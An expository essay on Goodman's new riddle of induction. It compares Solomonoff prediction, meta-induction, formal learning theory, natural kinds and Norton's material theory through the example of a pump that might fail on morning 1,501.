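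The probability also exceeds 2^(−K(n)) by at most a constant factor. A sequence has only one first zero, so it can begin with at most one of the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, and M's probabilities for these strings add up to at most 1. These probabilities are therefore weights on the numbers n. A computer can approximate them from below, and by a standard theorem, any such weights exceed 2^(−K(n)) by at most a constant factor. Dividing by M(1ⁿ) gives the conditional probability, and this raises the bound by at most another constant factor, because a short program prints ones forever and so keeps M(1ⁿ) above a fixed positive value.

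For a typical n near a million, the formula for code length gives about 20 + 9 = 29 bits. But 1,048,576 is 2^20, and a program can specify it by giving the exponent. The number 20 takes only about 9 bits. If we ignore the constants, the chances of a break on the next case are:

| | Typical n near 1 million | n = 2^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Hutter's repaired version | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
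| Solomonoff's prior | 1 in 540 million | 1 in 512 |

In Hutter's words, the predictor "fears doom on day 2^20 more than on a comparable random day". Hutter calls numbers like 2^20 magic numbers, and admits that treating them differently looks odd and may please prophets, but does not think it absurd. Programmers, for example, expected trouble on 1 January 2000 because of how computers stored dates. The number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two, and petal counts in some flowers follow the Fibonacci numbers. If a pump controller has a counter that overflows at 1,024, it would be sensible to assign the pump a higher probability of failure at a power of two.

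Nothing special happens on most simple dates, so most of the jumps in the probability that M gives to a zero are false alarms, but the limit on total error restricts them. If the ones continue forever, the probabilities of a zero add up to a finite total over all n, so they can exceed any fixed positive level only finitely many times. The jumps also depend on knowing when the count began. Nobody knows exactly how many times the sun has risen, and averaging over the possible starting dates smooths out the jumps.

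### Doubt that shrinks too slowly to measure

The chance of a break on the next morning is different from the chance of a break at any time in the future. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, studied the second using the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If the source never produces a counterexample, M's probability for the hypothesis tends to 1. But after t observations of a computable sequence, the remaining doubt is at least a constant times

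2^(−m(t)), where m(t) is the smallest value of K(n) among all n ≥ t

The doubt stays high because some date after t always has a short description. Suppose the pump has started on a million mornings. A program that prints ones until case 2^20 and then a zero fits every morning so far, and specifying the switch takes only about 9 bits. After that date passes, other late dates still have short descriptions. For example, 2^1000 has 302 digits, but its exponent takes only about 17 bits, the same as the number 1,500. If we ignore the constants again, no record anyone could collect would reduce the doubt below about 1 in 130,000.

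The function m(t) grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Suppose a computable function g grew without limit but never exceeded m. For any number k, a program could then find the first t at which g(t) ≥ k. The program would need only a description of k, which takes about log₂ k + 2 log₂ log₂ k bits, plus a constant. For large k, this describes t in far fewer than k bits, so K(t) < k. But K(t) ≥ m(t) ≥ g(t) ≥ k, which is a contradiction. The doubt therefore shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero.

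Under some other priors, the probability of a future switch falls faster. Suppose someone gives the continuing rule a weight of 1 and a switch at T a weight of 1/(T(T + 1)), before rescaling. These switch weights add up to 1, and after n successful mornings the surviving ones add up to 1/n. After a million mornings, the odds against any future switch are a million to one. The probability falls more slowly under Solomonoff's prior because it gives every switching date at least as much weight, up to a constant factor, as any prior that a short program can compute. Hutter proves this general property and uses it to argue that the prior predicts well. For late switches, it means that the probability of a switch at one typical date is very low, while the total probability of a switch at some date is unusually high for a prior.

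A further success can even lower the probability that the pattern will never break. Leike and Hutter prove that this happens infinitely often on a computable sequence that never breaks the pattern. Some programs print t outcomes and then run forever without printing more. They never print a counterexample, so they count in favour of the hypothesis until another outcome eliminates them. If we rescale M to ignore programs that stop printing, the probability drops only finitely many times on such a sequence. Leike and Hutter blame the principle that every positive instance must support a generalisation, not Solomonoff's method.

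### Why the error limit does not protect the next forecast

The limit on total error over an infinite future doesn't restrict when the error occurs, so it can't rule out a disaster tomorrow. Suppose the pump fails from morning 1,501 onwards. M gave that first failure a probability of about 2^(−17), so the log loss on that morning is about 17 bits. The program for this source is also about 17 bits longer than the program for a pump that always starts, which raises the limit by just enough to allow for the error. Hutter says that, after a fixed number of observations, the total bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance".

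Hutter gives a sharper limit on future errors. Up to a constant, it is (K(μ | past) + K(n)) ln 2, where K(μ | past) is the length of the shortest program for the source when the computer can also read the past observations. Hutter's example is a sequence that repeats one complicated image. If the image takes a million bits to describe, the original limit allows about a million errors. After the first image, the sharper limit allows only a small constant number, because the record already contains the image. A thousand ones contain no information about whether the pump will fail on morning 1,501, so the sharper limit still allows for that switch.

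*Law without law* (2017) faces the same difficulty in a theory of what an observer should expect to see next. One of its theorems states that if a simple test has always given the answer "yes", it will probably continue to do so. The theorem also covers a test that gives the same answers up to a very large number N and reverses them afterwards. The paper responds that the theorem holds only in the limit of long records, so for the test that reverses at N, the theorem is useful only once the record extends well past N.

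### Whether "short" depends on the computer

So far the continuing rule has had the shorter program, but program length depends on the computer. The main defence against this worry is the invariance theorem. For any two universal computers U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

Since U is universal, it can run an interpreter for V, and c is the length of that interpreter. To print x, U can load the interpreter and then run V's shortest program for x. Exchanging U and V gives a bound in the other direction, so the choice of computer changes all complexities by at most a constant.

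The theorem is weaker than it first appears because, as Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction*, the order of the choices matters. If we first choose two computers, the complexities per symbol that they assign converge as the strings get longer. But if we start with a particular string, we can find two computers that assign it complexities as far apart as we like. Someone who has seen 1,000 mornings and wants to forecast the next one is in the second situation, because their data is one fixed string.

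Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates the problem with two Python programs. A program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones takes six. But on a machine whose basic operations include the switch, which Neth calls "gruesome", the switching sequence has the shorter program. This is Goodman's symmetry, with programming languages in place of colour words. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), by contrast, lists grue among the problems that Solomonoff's theory promises to overcome but that need working out in more detail.

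We can build such a machine for the pump. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that mixing any effective hypothesis into a universal prior gives another universal prior. Suppose we put 99% of the weight on "starts until morning 1,500, then failures" and spread the remaining 1% as M does. After 1,000 starts, this prior still gives a probability of at least 99% to a failure on morning 1,501. If the pump starts that morning, the special hypothesis is ruled out and the forecasts match M's from then on. The prior's total log loss on any sequence exceeds M's by at most log₂ 100, or less than 7 bits, so it is almost as good as M by the standard of total error.

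*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) accepts that for any short record and any finite continuation, some universal computer predicts that continuation. As a remedy, it recommends putting our background knowledge, perhaps all of science, in front of the data, so that the combined record is long and the choice of computer matters less. This helps against a computer that happens to favour some arbitrary pattern, because most such patterns would conflict with the background knowledge.

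Adding a library of science to the record does not help against a hypothesis designed to agree with everything up to the threshold. In their paper on bad priors, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that copies the predictions of the universal prior M until an agent departs from a given policy. As long as the agent keeps to that policy, no observation can lower the environment's weight relative to M. We can construct a similar hypothesis that copies M's predictions up to case N and then predicts only failures. If N comes after the end of the library and the data, adding the library does not change this hypothesis's weight relative to M.

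It would be better to have a reason for excluding gruesome machines. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring that an acceptable computer have a short interpreter on some reference computer, or the other way round. But someone must still choose the reference computer, and if it is gruesome, other gruesome machines would count as acceptable.

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, looks for the reason in measurement. Any theory can become the one-line law Ξ = 0 if we define Ξ to contain all its assumptions, so brevity alone is worthless. Scorzato therefore compares only formulations whose basic terms we can measure directly, and requires a single direct measurement to give one connected range of values. If we measure an emerald's colour at about the time of the switch, with a slightly uncertain clock, the result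 is one range in terms of green and blue but two separate ranges in terms of grue and bleen, because we do not know on which side of the switch the measurement falls. This gives a principled objection to "grue" as a basic term. It also favours describing the pump by its starts and the date, in which case a rule that switches at 1,500 is longer because it must include that number. However, Scorzato does not try to show that theories chosen in this way are likely to succeed in future, and regards that demand as a return to Hume's original problem. His proposal describes how scientists choose between theories, and a sceptic can accept it without expecting the continuing rule to hold.

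Defenders of Solomonoff's prior can also reply that its different versions converge as data accumulate. Neth accepts this for the ideal prior, which no computer can calculate. But a usable method has to approximate that prior, and two computable approximations do not always converge. A defender who relies on convergence must therefore either give up the claim that approximations make the theory usable or explain why one approximation is better than another.

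### Dominance rather than simplicity

The proof of the error limit used only one fact about M, that it gives the true program a weight of at least 2^(−k). Any positive weight w would have worked, with a limit of −log₂ w. Theorists call this property dominance. A mixture dominates a set of hypotheses if its probability for every record is at least some fixed fraction of each hypothesis's probability for that record.

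Sterkenburg argues that dominance explains everything the theory proves about good prediction, and that simplicity adds nothing to the explanation. The evidence is a theorem about different ways of building the same class of predictors. Solomonoff fed a universal computer with fair coin flips, so shorter programs had more weight. We could instead use biased coins, or any other computable source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. Two programs of the same length might then have very different weights. Yet if we allow all suitable universal computers, we get exactly the same class of predictors. We also get the same class by taking the Bayesian mixtures over all effective hypotheses, with any computable set of positive weights. Favoring short programs is therefore only one of several equally accurate ways to describe what these predictors do.

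This also undermines an argument that the theory justifies Occam's razor. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) sets out the argument in two steps: Solomonoff's predictors favor simplicity, and they reliably converge on the truth, so favoring simplicity leads to the truth. In Bayesian terms, however, these predictors give positive weight to every effective source, and the proof of reliability assumes that the true source is one of them. A Bayesian who gives positive weight to every source in any countable set will converge if the true source is in that set. The proof therefore shows that the method works if its own assumption is true, and it gives no independent reason to prefer short programs.

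The 99% prior for the pump supports Sterkenburg's point, since it dominates every effective hypothesis and still predicts a failure on morning 1,501. But if a dominant prior's weights add up to 1, at most 1,000 switching dates can each have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. So whichever computer we choose, all but finitely many late switches must be improbable. This doesn't determine which dates are the exceptions, because we have to choose a language before we can call 1,500 an ordinary number and 2^20 a special one.

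Some proponents treat Solomonoff's prior as an ideal that real learning systems should approximate. Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation if we choose the right universal computer and limits on computing time. An approximation also loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive, because Hilary Putnam showed by a diagonal argument that no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence. Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to ask which assumptions a particular learner makes and when they are appropriate.

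### Accessibility in place of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity has no meaning independent of language. Any prior is a preference for simplicity in some code, because we can always give the shortest codes to whatever the prior favours. They replace simplicity with accessibility, which depends on what the forecaster already has. Information is accessible if short instructions are enough to retrieve it. To pass on the text of *Hamlet*, we could send the whole play, a compressed file, or a command that downloads it. If the recipient has memorised the play, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough.

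They use the term "information vantage point" for everything the forecaster can draw on, and represent it as a data store q that a universal computer can read. A program can use anything in q by pointing to it. For instance, if q contains a Python interpreter, a program can call it without including it. The new predictor, M^q, is Solomonoff's prior for a computer with access to q. This reduces the problem of choosing a computer, because a program needs only a short pointer to use any language the forecaster already has.

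Their regret theorem compares M^q with a rival predictor that runs on code p. For any finite record x, with no assumption about where x came from,

total log loss of M^q − total log loss of the rival ≤ I + constant

Here I is the information that p adds about x, measured as the number of bits by which the log loss on x would fall if the computer could read p as well as q. The constant depends only on the underlying universal computer. A rival can therefore beat M^q by a wide margin only if its code already contains information about the data that the forecaster lacks.

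A universal computer that can read p can simulate the rival, so its predictor M^p does at least as well as the rival, up to a constant. Giving that computer q as well cannot make its predictions much worse, since a program can ignore q. The rival's advantage over M^q is therefore at most I, the advantage of having both p and q over having q alone.

A second theorem limits how much of the missing information a short program can supply. If a program of r bits, with access to q and to random coin flips, writes the rival's code, the expected value of I is at most r plus a constant. Writing out a huge collection of predictors does not avoid this limit. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible books, where directions to a particular book would be about as long as the book itself. Similarly, a short program can list a threshold predictor for every T, but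 picking out the right one still takes about K(T) bits.

Suppose the pump fails from morning 1,501, and nothing in q suggests this date. A rival that predicted the failure perfectly outperforms M^q by about 17 bits, but only because its code contained the date, which the owner had no way of picking out from all the others. Now suppose q includes the manufacturer's data sheet, which gives the bearing a life of 1,500 starts. A program can then refer to the data sheet instead of spelling out the number, so a switch at 1,500 adds only a few bits to the program. M^q would give a failure on morning 1,501 a much higher probability than one on morning 1,437. This is a considerable improvement on a theory in which failures are especially likely at powers of two. It also matches the mechanic's objection to exchangeability, since a mechanic who knows about bearings has a different q.

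The theorem's guarantee is relative. Ebtekar and colleagues say that they cannot be sure M^q will predict accurately, only that no realistic alternative will do much better. Like the earlier limit, theirs applies to a total, so it allows a single large error at T. The hidden constant matters here too, because an advantage of a few bits is negligible over a million forecasts but may be the entire difference between the continuing rule and one that switches at an accessible date. They note that a suitable choice of the underlying computer makes all the constants in their paper small, but that choice is again a choice of language.

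The theorem also holds for every q, including one that gives a switch a short program for no good reason. If a community had always classified things as grue and bleen, its books and instruments would make those terms accessible, and M^q would give the switch at t a higher probability with that community's q than with ours. Ebtekar and colleagues can say that neither community could have used its own information much better, but not which has the better information about what happens after t, because everything either community has stored dates from before t.

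## The view that only long-run success can be promised

Every record we have dates from before the switch, so no method can guarantee a correct forecast after it. Some philosophers accept this and recommend a method that would eventually reach the truth if observations went on forever, or at least would do so whenever some method could.

### Reichenbach's vindication

In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach defended a method known as the straight rule. If a pump has started on 970 of its first 1,000 mornings, the rule estimates that it will start on 97% of mornings in the long run, and the estimate changes as the record grows. If the proportion of starts settles towards some limit, the estimates converge to that limit, because they are the proportions observed so far. If it does not settle, there is no limit for any method to find. So the straight rule succeeds if any method does, and we lose nothing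 by using it.

Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* reviews the weak points of Reichenbach's argument. One is that infinitely many other rules converge to the same limit as the straight rule. For example, the argument equally supports a rule that answers "0%" until morning 1,500 and copies the straight rule from then on.

Forecasts can also succeed where no limit exists, which is a more damaging problem. Suppose the pump starts once, fails twice, starts four times, fails eight times, and so on. The proportion of starts swings forever between one third and about two thirds, so the straight rule's estimate never settles. But anyone who has noticed the doubling can forecast every morning correctly, and so could a clairvoyant. Reichenbach replied that we would then have inductive grounds to trust the clairvoyant, whose forecasts have a good record. He never worked out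 the details of this reply, and it is hard to see how one rule could be applied to the pump and to its rival forecasters at the same time.

### Weighting forecasters by their records

Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, keeps Reichenbach's reply and drops the rest. His "meta-induction" is induction about methods. Each morning, m methods each forecast a number between 0 (failure) and 1 (start), and the meta-inductivist forecasts a weighted average of them. A forecast's loss is its distance from the outcome, and its score is 1 minus the loss. After n mornings, a method with total score S has a weight proportional to

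exp(ηS), where η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1))

For every possible sequence of outcomes, the average scores then satisfy

best method's average − meta-inductivist's average ≤ 1.77 √(ln m / n)

Whatever the world is like, the meta-inductivist with ten methods does at most 0.085 per morning worse than the best of them after 1,000 mornings, and at most 0.003 worse after a million.

The averaging is essential, because copying whichever method has done best so far can do much worse than the better method. Suppose one method always forecasts a start, another always forecasts a failure, and the outcome is always the opposite of what the copied method forecasts. The copier is then wrong every morning, although one of the two methods must be right at least half the time.

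Schurz's justification of ordinary induction has two steps. First, the mathematics shows that meta-induction does nearly as well as the best available method. Second, meta-induction favours scientific methods because they have had better records than clairvoyants and guessers. Schurz argues that the justification is not circular, because the first step does not rely on induction.

The argument works against clairvoyants because their records are poor, but a threshold predictor's record is perfect until T. Suppose the methods are the continuing rule and the threshold predictor with T = 1,500, and the pump has started on all 1,500 mornings so far. Their scores and therefore their weights are equal, so the meta-inductivist's forecast for morning 1,501 is one half. If the pump keeps starting, the threshold predictor's weight takes 78 mornings to fall below 1%. If the pump fails from morning 1,501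 on, the continuing rule's weight falls at the same rate.

Sterkenburg concludes that meta-induction can at best justify following science "for now". Schurz answers that any justification from experience is open to revision, and extends the method to forecasts of distant events. He argues that good records can then support treating past and future cases as exchangeable. But forecasts about mornings after T can't be scored until those mornings come, however early someone made them, so the extension doesn't favour either of two predictors that differ only after T. Schurz accepts that laws claimed to hold forever need support from principles beyond predictive success.

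### Counting changes of mind

Formal learning theory, which studies methods that are guaranteed to reach the truth eventually, offers a way to choose between hypotheses that fit the data equally well. *Means-Ends Epistemology* (Schulte, 2001) applies it to Goodman's emeralds. The possible hypotheses are "all emeralds are green" and, for each number t, "all emeralds before the t-th are green, and the rest are blue". We know that one of them is true, and we examine the emeralds one at a time.

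A learner is reliable if, whichever hypothesis is true, the learner eventually adopts it and never drops it. A learner who predicts green until a blue emerald appears is reliable. If all emeralds are green, this learner is right from the start, and if not, the first blue emerald reveals the switch date. A learner who always expects the next emerald to be blue is not reliable, because if all emeralds are green, that learner never adopts the true hypothesis.

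Reliability alone allows almost anything in the short run. A learner could expect a switch while examining the first million emeralds and only then begin to project green. Schulte therefore adds another aim, to minimize the worst-case number of mind changes. A learner changes its mind whenever it drops a conjecture, whether for another one or for no opinion.

The learner who projects green changes at most once. Compare one who begins by projecting a switch at the third emerald:

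| Emeralds seen | Projects green | Projects a switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | All green | Blue from the third |
| Two green | All green | Blue from the third |
| Three green | All green | All green (change 1) |
| Three green, then one blue | Blue from the fourth (change 1) | Blue from the fourth (change 2) |

The second learner cannot avoid this by choosing a later switch date after seeing the third emerald, because that is also a change. If green emeralds keep coming, a reliable learner must eventually adopt "all green". If the next emerald is then blue, the learner must change again. The same argument applies to any initial switch date.

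A learner who offers no opinion for a while and then projects green also changes opinion at most once, but takes longer than necessary to reach the truth. Schulte excludes such learners by requiring that no other reliable method reach the truth at least as soon in every case and sooner in some. Projecting green is then the only method that meets all the requirements.

The argument depends on which observations refute which hypotheses, not on any assumption that green is more probable or simpler to describe. A blue emerald settles the switch date permanently, but no number of green ones can establish that all emeralds are green. These relations stay the same if we translate everything into Goodman's "grue" and "bleen", so speakers of both languages should make the same forecast.

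The argument from counting mind changes depends on there being many possible switch dates. If the only possibilities are "all green" and a switch at one known t, a learner who waits until t to guess never has to change their mind. A learner who guesses earlier may have to change once, whichever guess they make. For a pump that can fail only at T = 1,500, counting mind changes gives no reason to predict that it will start on morning 1,501.

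The case for green also depends on treating every change of hypothesis as equally bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes a newer standard, from Genin and Kelly, that counts only changes from a true hypothesis to a false one. Replacing one false switch date with another does not count, so a learner can keep projecting switches for any finite time without penalty. This standard is easier to defend, since losing the truth is clearly worse than exchanging one error for another, but it no longer singles out green.

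### Chart's objection

David Chart objected that a different set of alternatives makes Schulte's method favour grue. His alternatives include emeralds that are green up to some point, then blue for a while, and then green forever. The effect is easy to reproduce with a pump that someone may repair. Suppose the only possibilities are:

- the pump starts every morning;
- it fails from morning 1,501 onwards, permanently;
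- it fails from morning 1,501 until some later morning u, and starts every morning from u onwards, where u can be any number above 1,501.

A learner who projects "starts every morning" may have to change conjectures twice. If the pump fails on morning 1,501, the learner drops that conjecture. If the failures go on, the learner must eventually conjecture that they are permanent, and then the pump may start again. A learner who projects permanent failure from the beginning changes at most once, because a start on morning 1,501 or any later morning settles which hypothesis is true. So after 1,000 starts in a row, a learner who aims to minimise mind changes should forecast a permanent breakdown on morning 1,501.

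In *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously*, Schulte accepts that Chart's construction is correct. He replies that his theory is a way to choose a hypothesis from a given set of alternatives and doesn't determine which alternatives should be in the set. He took his own alternatives from Goodman's writings, and thinks Chart's example shows that the method has no built-in bias towards green.

This is a fair defence of the theory, but it moves the problem to the list of alternatives. Nobody would expect a breakdown merely because repairs are possible, and that must be because we think a breakdown on that particular morning is unlikely. Mind-change counts don't depend on how likely each alternative is. A longer list can also leave the theory with no advice to give. If the pump may break down and recover any finite number of times, we can force a reliable learner to change its conjecture whenever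 it settles on one, so no reliable method has a maximum number of changes to minimise.

### Putnam's diagonal theorem

Reichenbach's student Hilary Putnam asked whether a single method could, without needing a list, eventually detect every computable pattern, meaning every pattern that some program can generate. In 1963 he proved that no computable method can. Sterkenburg gives a short proof.

For any computable predictor p, we can build a sequence one outcome at a time. At each step, we run p on the outcomes so far and choose a next outcome to which p gives a probability of one half or less. At least one of the two possible outcomes always qualifies, because their probabilities add up to 1. If both qualify, we choose a start.

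These instructions are a program, so the sequence is computable. But p never gives the actual outcome a probability above one half, so its forecasts never converge to the truth. On every outcome, p loses at least one bit, while a predictor that runs the program for the sequence makes no errors.

The sequence can be simple. Laplace's rule gives a start a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s starts in n mornings. This is 1/2 before the first morning, so we choose a start. The probability of another start is then 2/3, so we choose a failure, which brings it back to 1/2. Continuing in this way, we alternate starts and failures forever. The pattern is easy to see, but Laplace's rule never gives the actual next outcome a probability above 1/2.

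We can also begin the construction later, so that the pump starts on each of the first 1,500 mornings and we choose every outcome after that to defeat p. So for any computable predictor and any T, some computable sequence follows the continuing rule up to T and defeats the predictor on every morning after T.

Solomonoff's predictor converges on every computable sequence, so by Putnam's theorem it is not computable. Its defenders reply that we can approximate it. But its forecast is a ratio of two quantities that a program can only approach from below, so estimates of the ratio may rise and fall, and a later one need not be closer to the true value. Someone must therefore decide when to stop calculating and issue each forecast. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is computable, and Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which it fails. If no program could make the decision,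 Sterkenburg sees little sense in calling the ideal forecast attainable.

Computable learners can still succeed on narrower families of patterns. Projecting green until a blue emerald appears takes only a few lines of code, and it works for every hypothesis on Schulte's original list. An obvious general strategy is to order the possible patterns by simplicity and forecast with the first one that fits the data. With unlimited computing power, this always works for a countable list. But Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* shows that some families of patterns defeat every computable learner who uses this strategy, even though other computable learners can learn them. Computable Bayesians can learn any family that a computable learner can, but in general they cannot become highly confident in their forecasts, however much data they see.

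### Neth's dilemma

As Neth points out, different versions of Solomonoff's prior converge, but their computable approximations need not. Putnam's theorem explains the difference. Each ideal version gives every record at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other version gives it. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that, with probability 1, the ideal versions' forecasts come to agree.

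Computable approximations lose this guarantee. Any computable predictor gives probability zero to the infinite sequence that Putnam's construction builds against it, because each new outcome multiplies the probability it gives the record so far by one half or less. Another computable predictor may give that sequence a positive probability. Along the sequence, the first predictor's probabilities then eventually fall below any fixed fraction of the second's, so the theorem by Blackwell and Dubins does not apply.

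For example, suppose one forecaster treats every morning as a fair coin flip. Putnam's construction, with ties counted as starts, then produces a pump that always starts. A second forecaster splits its prior equally between "always starts" and coin flips. After ten starts, the second gives the next start a probability of 0.9995, while the first still gives it 0.5. They continue to disagree however many starts follow, because the first always gives zero probability to the pump starting forever, while the second gives it a probability that approaches 1. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved that whenever the guarantee fails in this way, at least one of the two forecasters must give a positive probability to the two ending up in maximal disagreement. Here, the second forecaster initially gives that outcome a probability of one half.

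These two are crude, but Neth's argument applies to any computable probabilities, however carefully designed to imitate the ideal. The dilemma is that nobody can run the ideal predictor, for which the choice of computer stops mattering, while a "gruesome" choice may affect an approximation's forecasts forever.

One response is to accept only approximations that agree about which sequences have probability zero. They would then converge, but each would exclude some computable sequence before seeing any data. Solomonoff's prior was supposed to avoid such assumptions. Another response is to say that our real probabilities are Solomonoff's and that an approximation is just a way of reporting them. Neth doubts that a person or machine limited to computable behaviour could have incomputable probabilities.

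### Acting before T

A learner can be certain to converge on the truth without any fixed time by which it must do so. Schulte proves that a reliable learner can guarantee the truth by a fixed deadline only if the observations are sure to settle the question by then. In the emerald case, there is no time by which the observations are sure to settle it.

There is also no limit on how many times a reliable learner's current conjecture may be false. The learner who projects green changes conjecture at most once, but if the millionth emerald is the first blue one, "all emeralds are green" was false after each of the first 999,999. As William James put it, "no bell tolls" to mark the moment when a learner has reached the truth for good.

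Convergence also doesn't constrain any particular forecast. A method that converges will still converge if we replace its first 1,501 forecasts with anything we like. Long-run success therefore gives an owner deciding whether to rely on the pump on morning 1,501 no more reason to forecast a start than a failure. Wesley Salmon concluded that Reichenbach's approach needed separate rules for the short run. Schulte's mind-change count and Schurz's weights are attempts to do without such rules, but the count depends on the list of alternatives, and the weights give a forecast of one half when the records are tied.

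How much this matters depends on how much harm an error does. For someone who makes a million low-stakes forecasts, one unexpected failure adds a millionth to the average loss, and a method that recovers quickly is useful. But the theorems assume that the forecaster survives each error and goes on observing. If the pump keeps a mine from flooding and the crew is underground, observation may end with the first missed failure. The owner then needs a reason to expect the pump to start on that particular morning.

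## The view that structure in the world settles it

A mechanic would inspect the pump to judge whether it will start on morning 1,501. It probably will if the bearing is sound, but it may not if the bearing is nearly worn through. Some philosophers think every good induction works this way. They hold that whether the continuing rule deserves more trust than a threshold predictor depends on facts about pumps or emeralds, and that no general theory of evidence can replace those facts.

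### Natural kinds and mechanisms

Quine's *Natural Kinds* (1969) argues that similarity between cases tends to confirm an induction. Two green emeralds are more alike than two grue emeralds when one of the grue emeralds is green and the other is blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) describes a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests. The chemical elements are the standard example. Jade is not a natural kind, because the name covers two different minerals.

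Natural selection before T could not have led our ancestors to prefer green to grue. But Quine relied on science as well as an inherited sense of similarity. People made their first inductions using that sense, and those inductions grew into science, which then corrected that sense. For instance, things of the same colour look alike to us, but physicists find no deep similarity between them. Zoologists can use the date of two animals' closest common ancestor instead of a general judgement of how similar they are. Quine expected every mature science to replace the general notion of similarity with something more specific.

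Appealing to natural kinds risks circularity. Valero, in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, identifies the naturalness of a kind with its projectibility, or how well generalisations about it carry over to new cases. If that is all naturalness is, calling emeralds a natural kind only repeats that we can generalise about them.

Richard Boyd instead argues that the members of a kind share a cluster of properties because some mechanism keeps those properties together. In a species that relies on camouflage, predators eat the oddly coloured individuals, so the next generation has nearly the same colouring. Knowing the mechanism also helps us see when the pattern might break. If the background changes colour, as it did for the peppered moth, the species may change too.

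Emeralds are green because traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal absorb much of the non-green light. This process does not depend on when somebody first examines the stone, so it gives no reason to expect blue emeralds after T. Someone who predicts them would need to identify a cause that begins to act at T. The pump's bearing, by contrast, wears a little with each start. The date itself does not cause the wear, but starts accumulate over time, so the mechanism gives a reason to expect a failure eventually.

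This argument is only as strong as our knowledge of the mechanism. A mechanic who has inspected the bearing but not the controller's software cannot rule out that a day counter in the software will overflow. The philosopher Carl Craver has also objected that we decide partly by convention whether two mechanisms are of the same kind. A sceptic could describe "predators that spare green insects before T and blue ones afterwards" as a single mechanism.

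### The material theory of induction

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, drops the search for a general rule altogether. Consider two inferences:

- Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

Chemistry textbooks rely on inferences like the one about bismuth, but the one about wax is unreliable. Both have the same form, so their form cannot explain the difference. Norton explains it by the fact that bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, while "wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton calls a fact that supports an induction in this way its material postulate. The generalization about elements has exceptions, such as sulphur, which has several forms with different melting points.

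The uniformity of nature is too vague to serve as a single postulate for all induction, as the grue example showed. Norton adds that a principle that specifies where nature is uniform is just a list of particular facts. Bertrand Russell, for example, postulated among other things that things cannot act on each other at a distance. If all induction depended on that, induction would be impossible in a universe where they can.

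Norton (2014), in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, uses Marie Curie's work to show how selectively scientists generalise. From a tenth of a gram of radium chloride, she concluded that radium chloride crystals look exactly like those of barium chloride. She did not conclude that all radium chloride is in Paris, or that it always comes in tenths of a gram, although her sample supported those generalisations just as well. Haüy's principle justified her choice. Under this principle, a result of nineteenth-century chemistry, each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form.

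The material theory sometimes favours a threshold predictor over the continuing rule. Suppose we heat water one degree at a time at sea level, and it is liquid at all 80 readings from 20°C to 99°C. Anyone who knows about boiling will still choose the predictor that switches at 100°C.

Norton also objects to the probabilistic arguments for the continuing rule. Suppose we know that a pump will fail on exactly one of the next 10,000 mornings, but have no evidence about which. If we give each morning a probability of 1 in 10,000, we become 99.99% sure that the pump will start tomorrow. Norton calls this kind of reasoning a fallacy because it gets near-certainty from a complete lack of evidence. Solomonoff's prior gives each late switch a low weight partly for the same reason, since infinitely many dates must share a finite total. A Bayesian can answer that prior probabilities are opinions and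 need no evidence. Norton replies that nothing in the mathematics then shows where opinion becomes evidential support.

Norton's account raises the question of how we know the material postulates. We learned by induction that elements are uniform, but that induction relied on other postulates, which we also learned by induction. Norton accepts this regress but argues that it is neither clearly infinite nor clearly harmful. Tracing it back just means giving the reasons for one scientific belief after another, and the chain may end in plain facts of experience. He concedes that how it ends is an open question.

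The chain does not help rule out late switches, however it ends. As with the gems, every fact in the chain rests on observations made before T, and those observations fit a grue version of the fact equally well.

The material theory therefore does not answer Hume's sceptic, but it helps the pump's owner. Norton points out that it moves the risk of error from a general pattern of reasoning to a particular fact, which we can investigate. The owner can measure the bearing, but cannot measure how reliable induction is in general.

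### Counting the features a rule uses

Aaronson and colleagues state a version of this view mathematically. They assume that experience comes divided into features, such as the pixels of a photograph, and that the true rule is sparse, meaning that it depends on only a few of them.

Their cat-and-dog classifier, whose training photographs all have a red top-left pixel, shows why this might help. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The correct rule is x. The rival is x ⊕ y, which is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1:

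| | Correct rule, x | Rival, x ⊕ y |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | 0 | 0 |
| Dog, red pixel | 1 | 1 |
| Cat, yellow pixel | 0 | 1 |
| Dog, yellow pixel | 1 | 0 |

The training photographs cover only the top two rows, where the rules agree. A neural network can represent both rules almost equally easily, so a preference for short descriptions hardly favors either one. But the correct rule uses one feature and the other uses two.

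Grue works the same way. Suppose the inputs are the time t and a number e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire, and the output is 1 for green and 0 for blue. The two rules are

green: f(t, e) = e

grue: f(t, e) = e if t < T, and 1 − e otherwise

The green rule ignores the time, while the grue rule needs both inputs.

### From the classic bound to a bound for sparse rules

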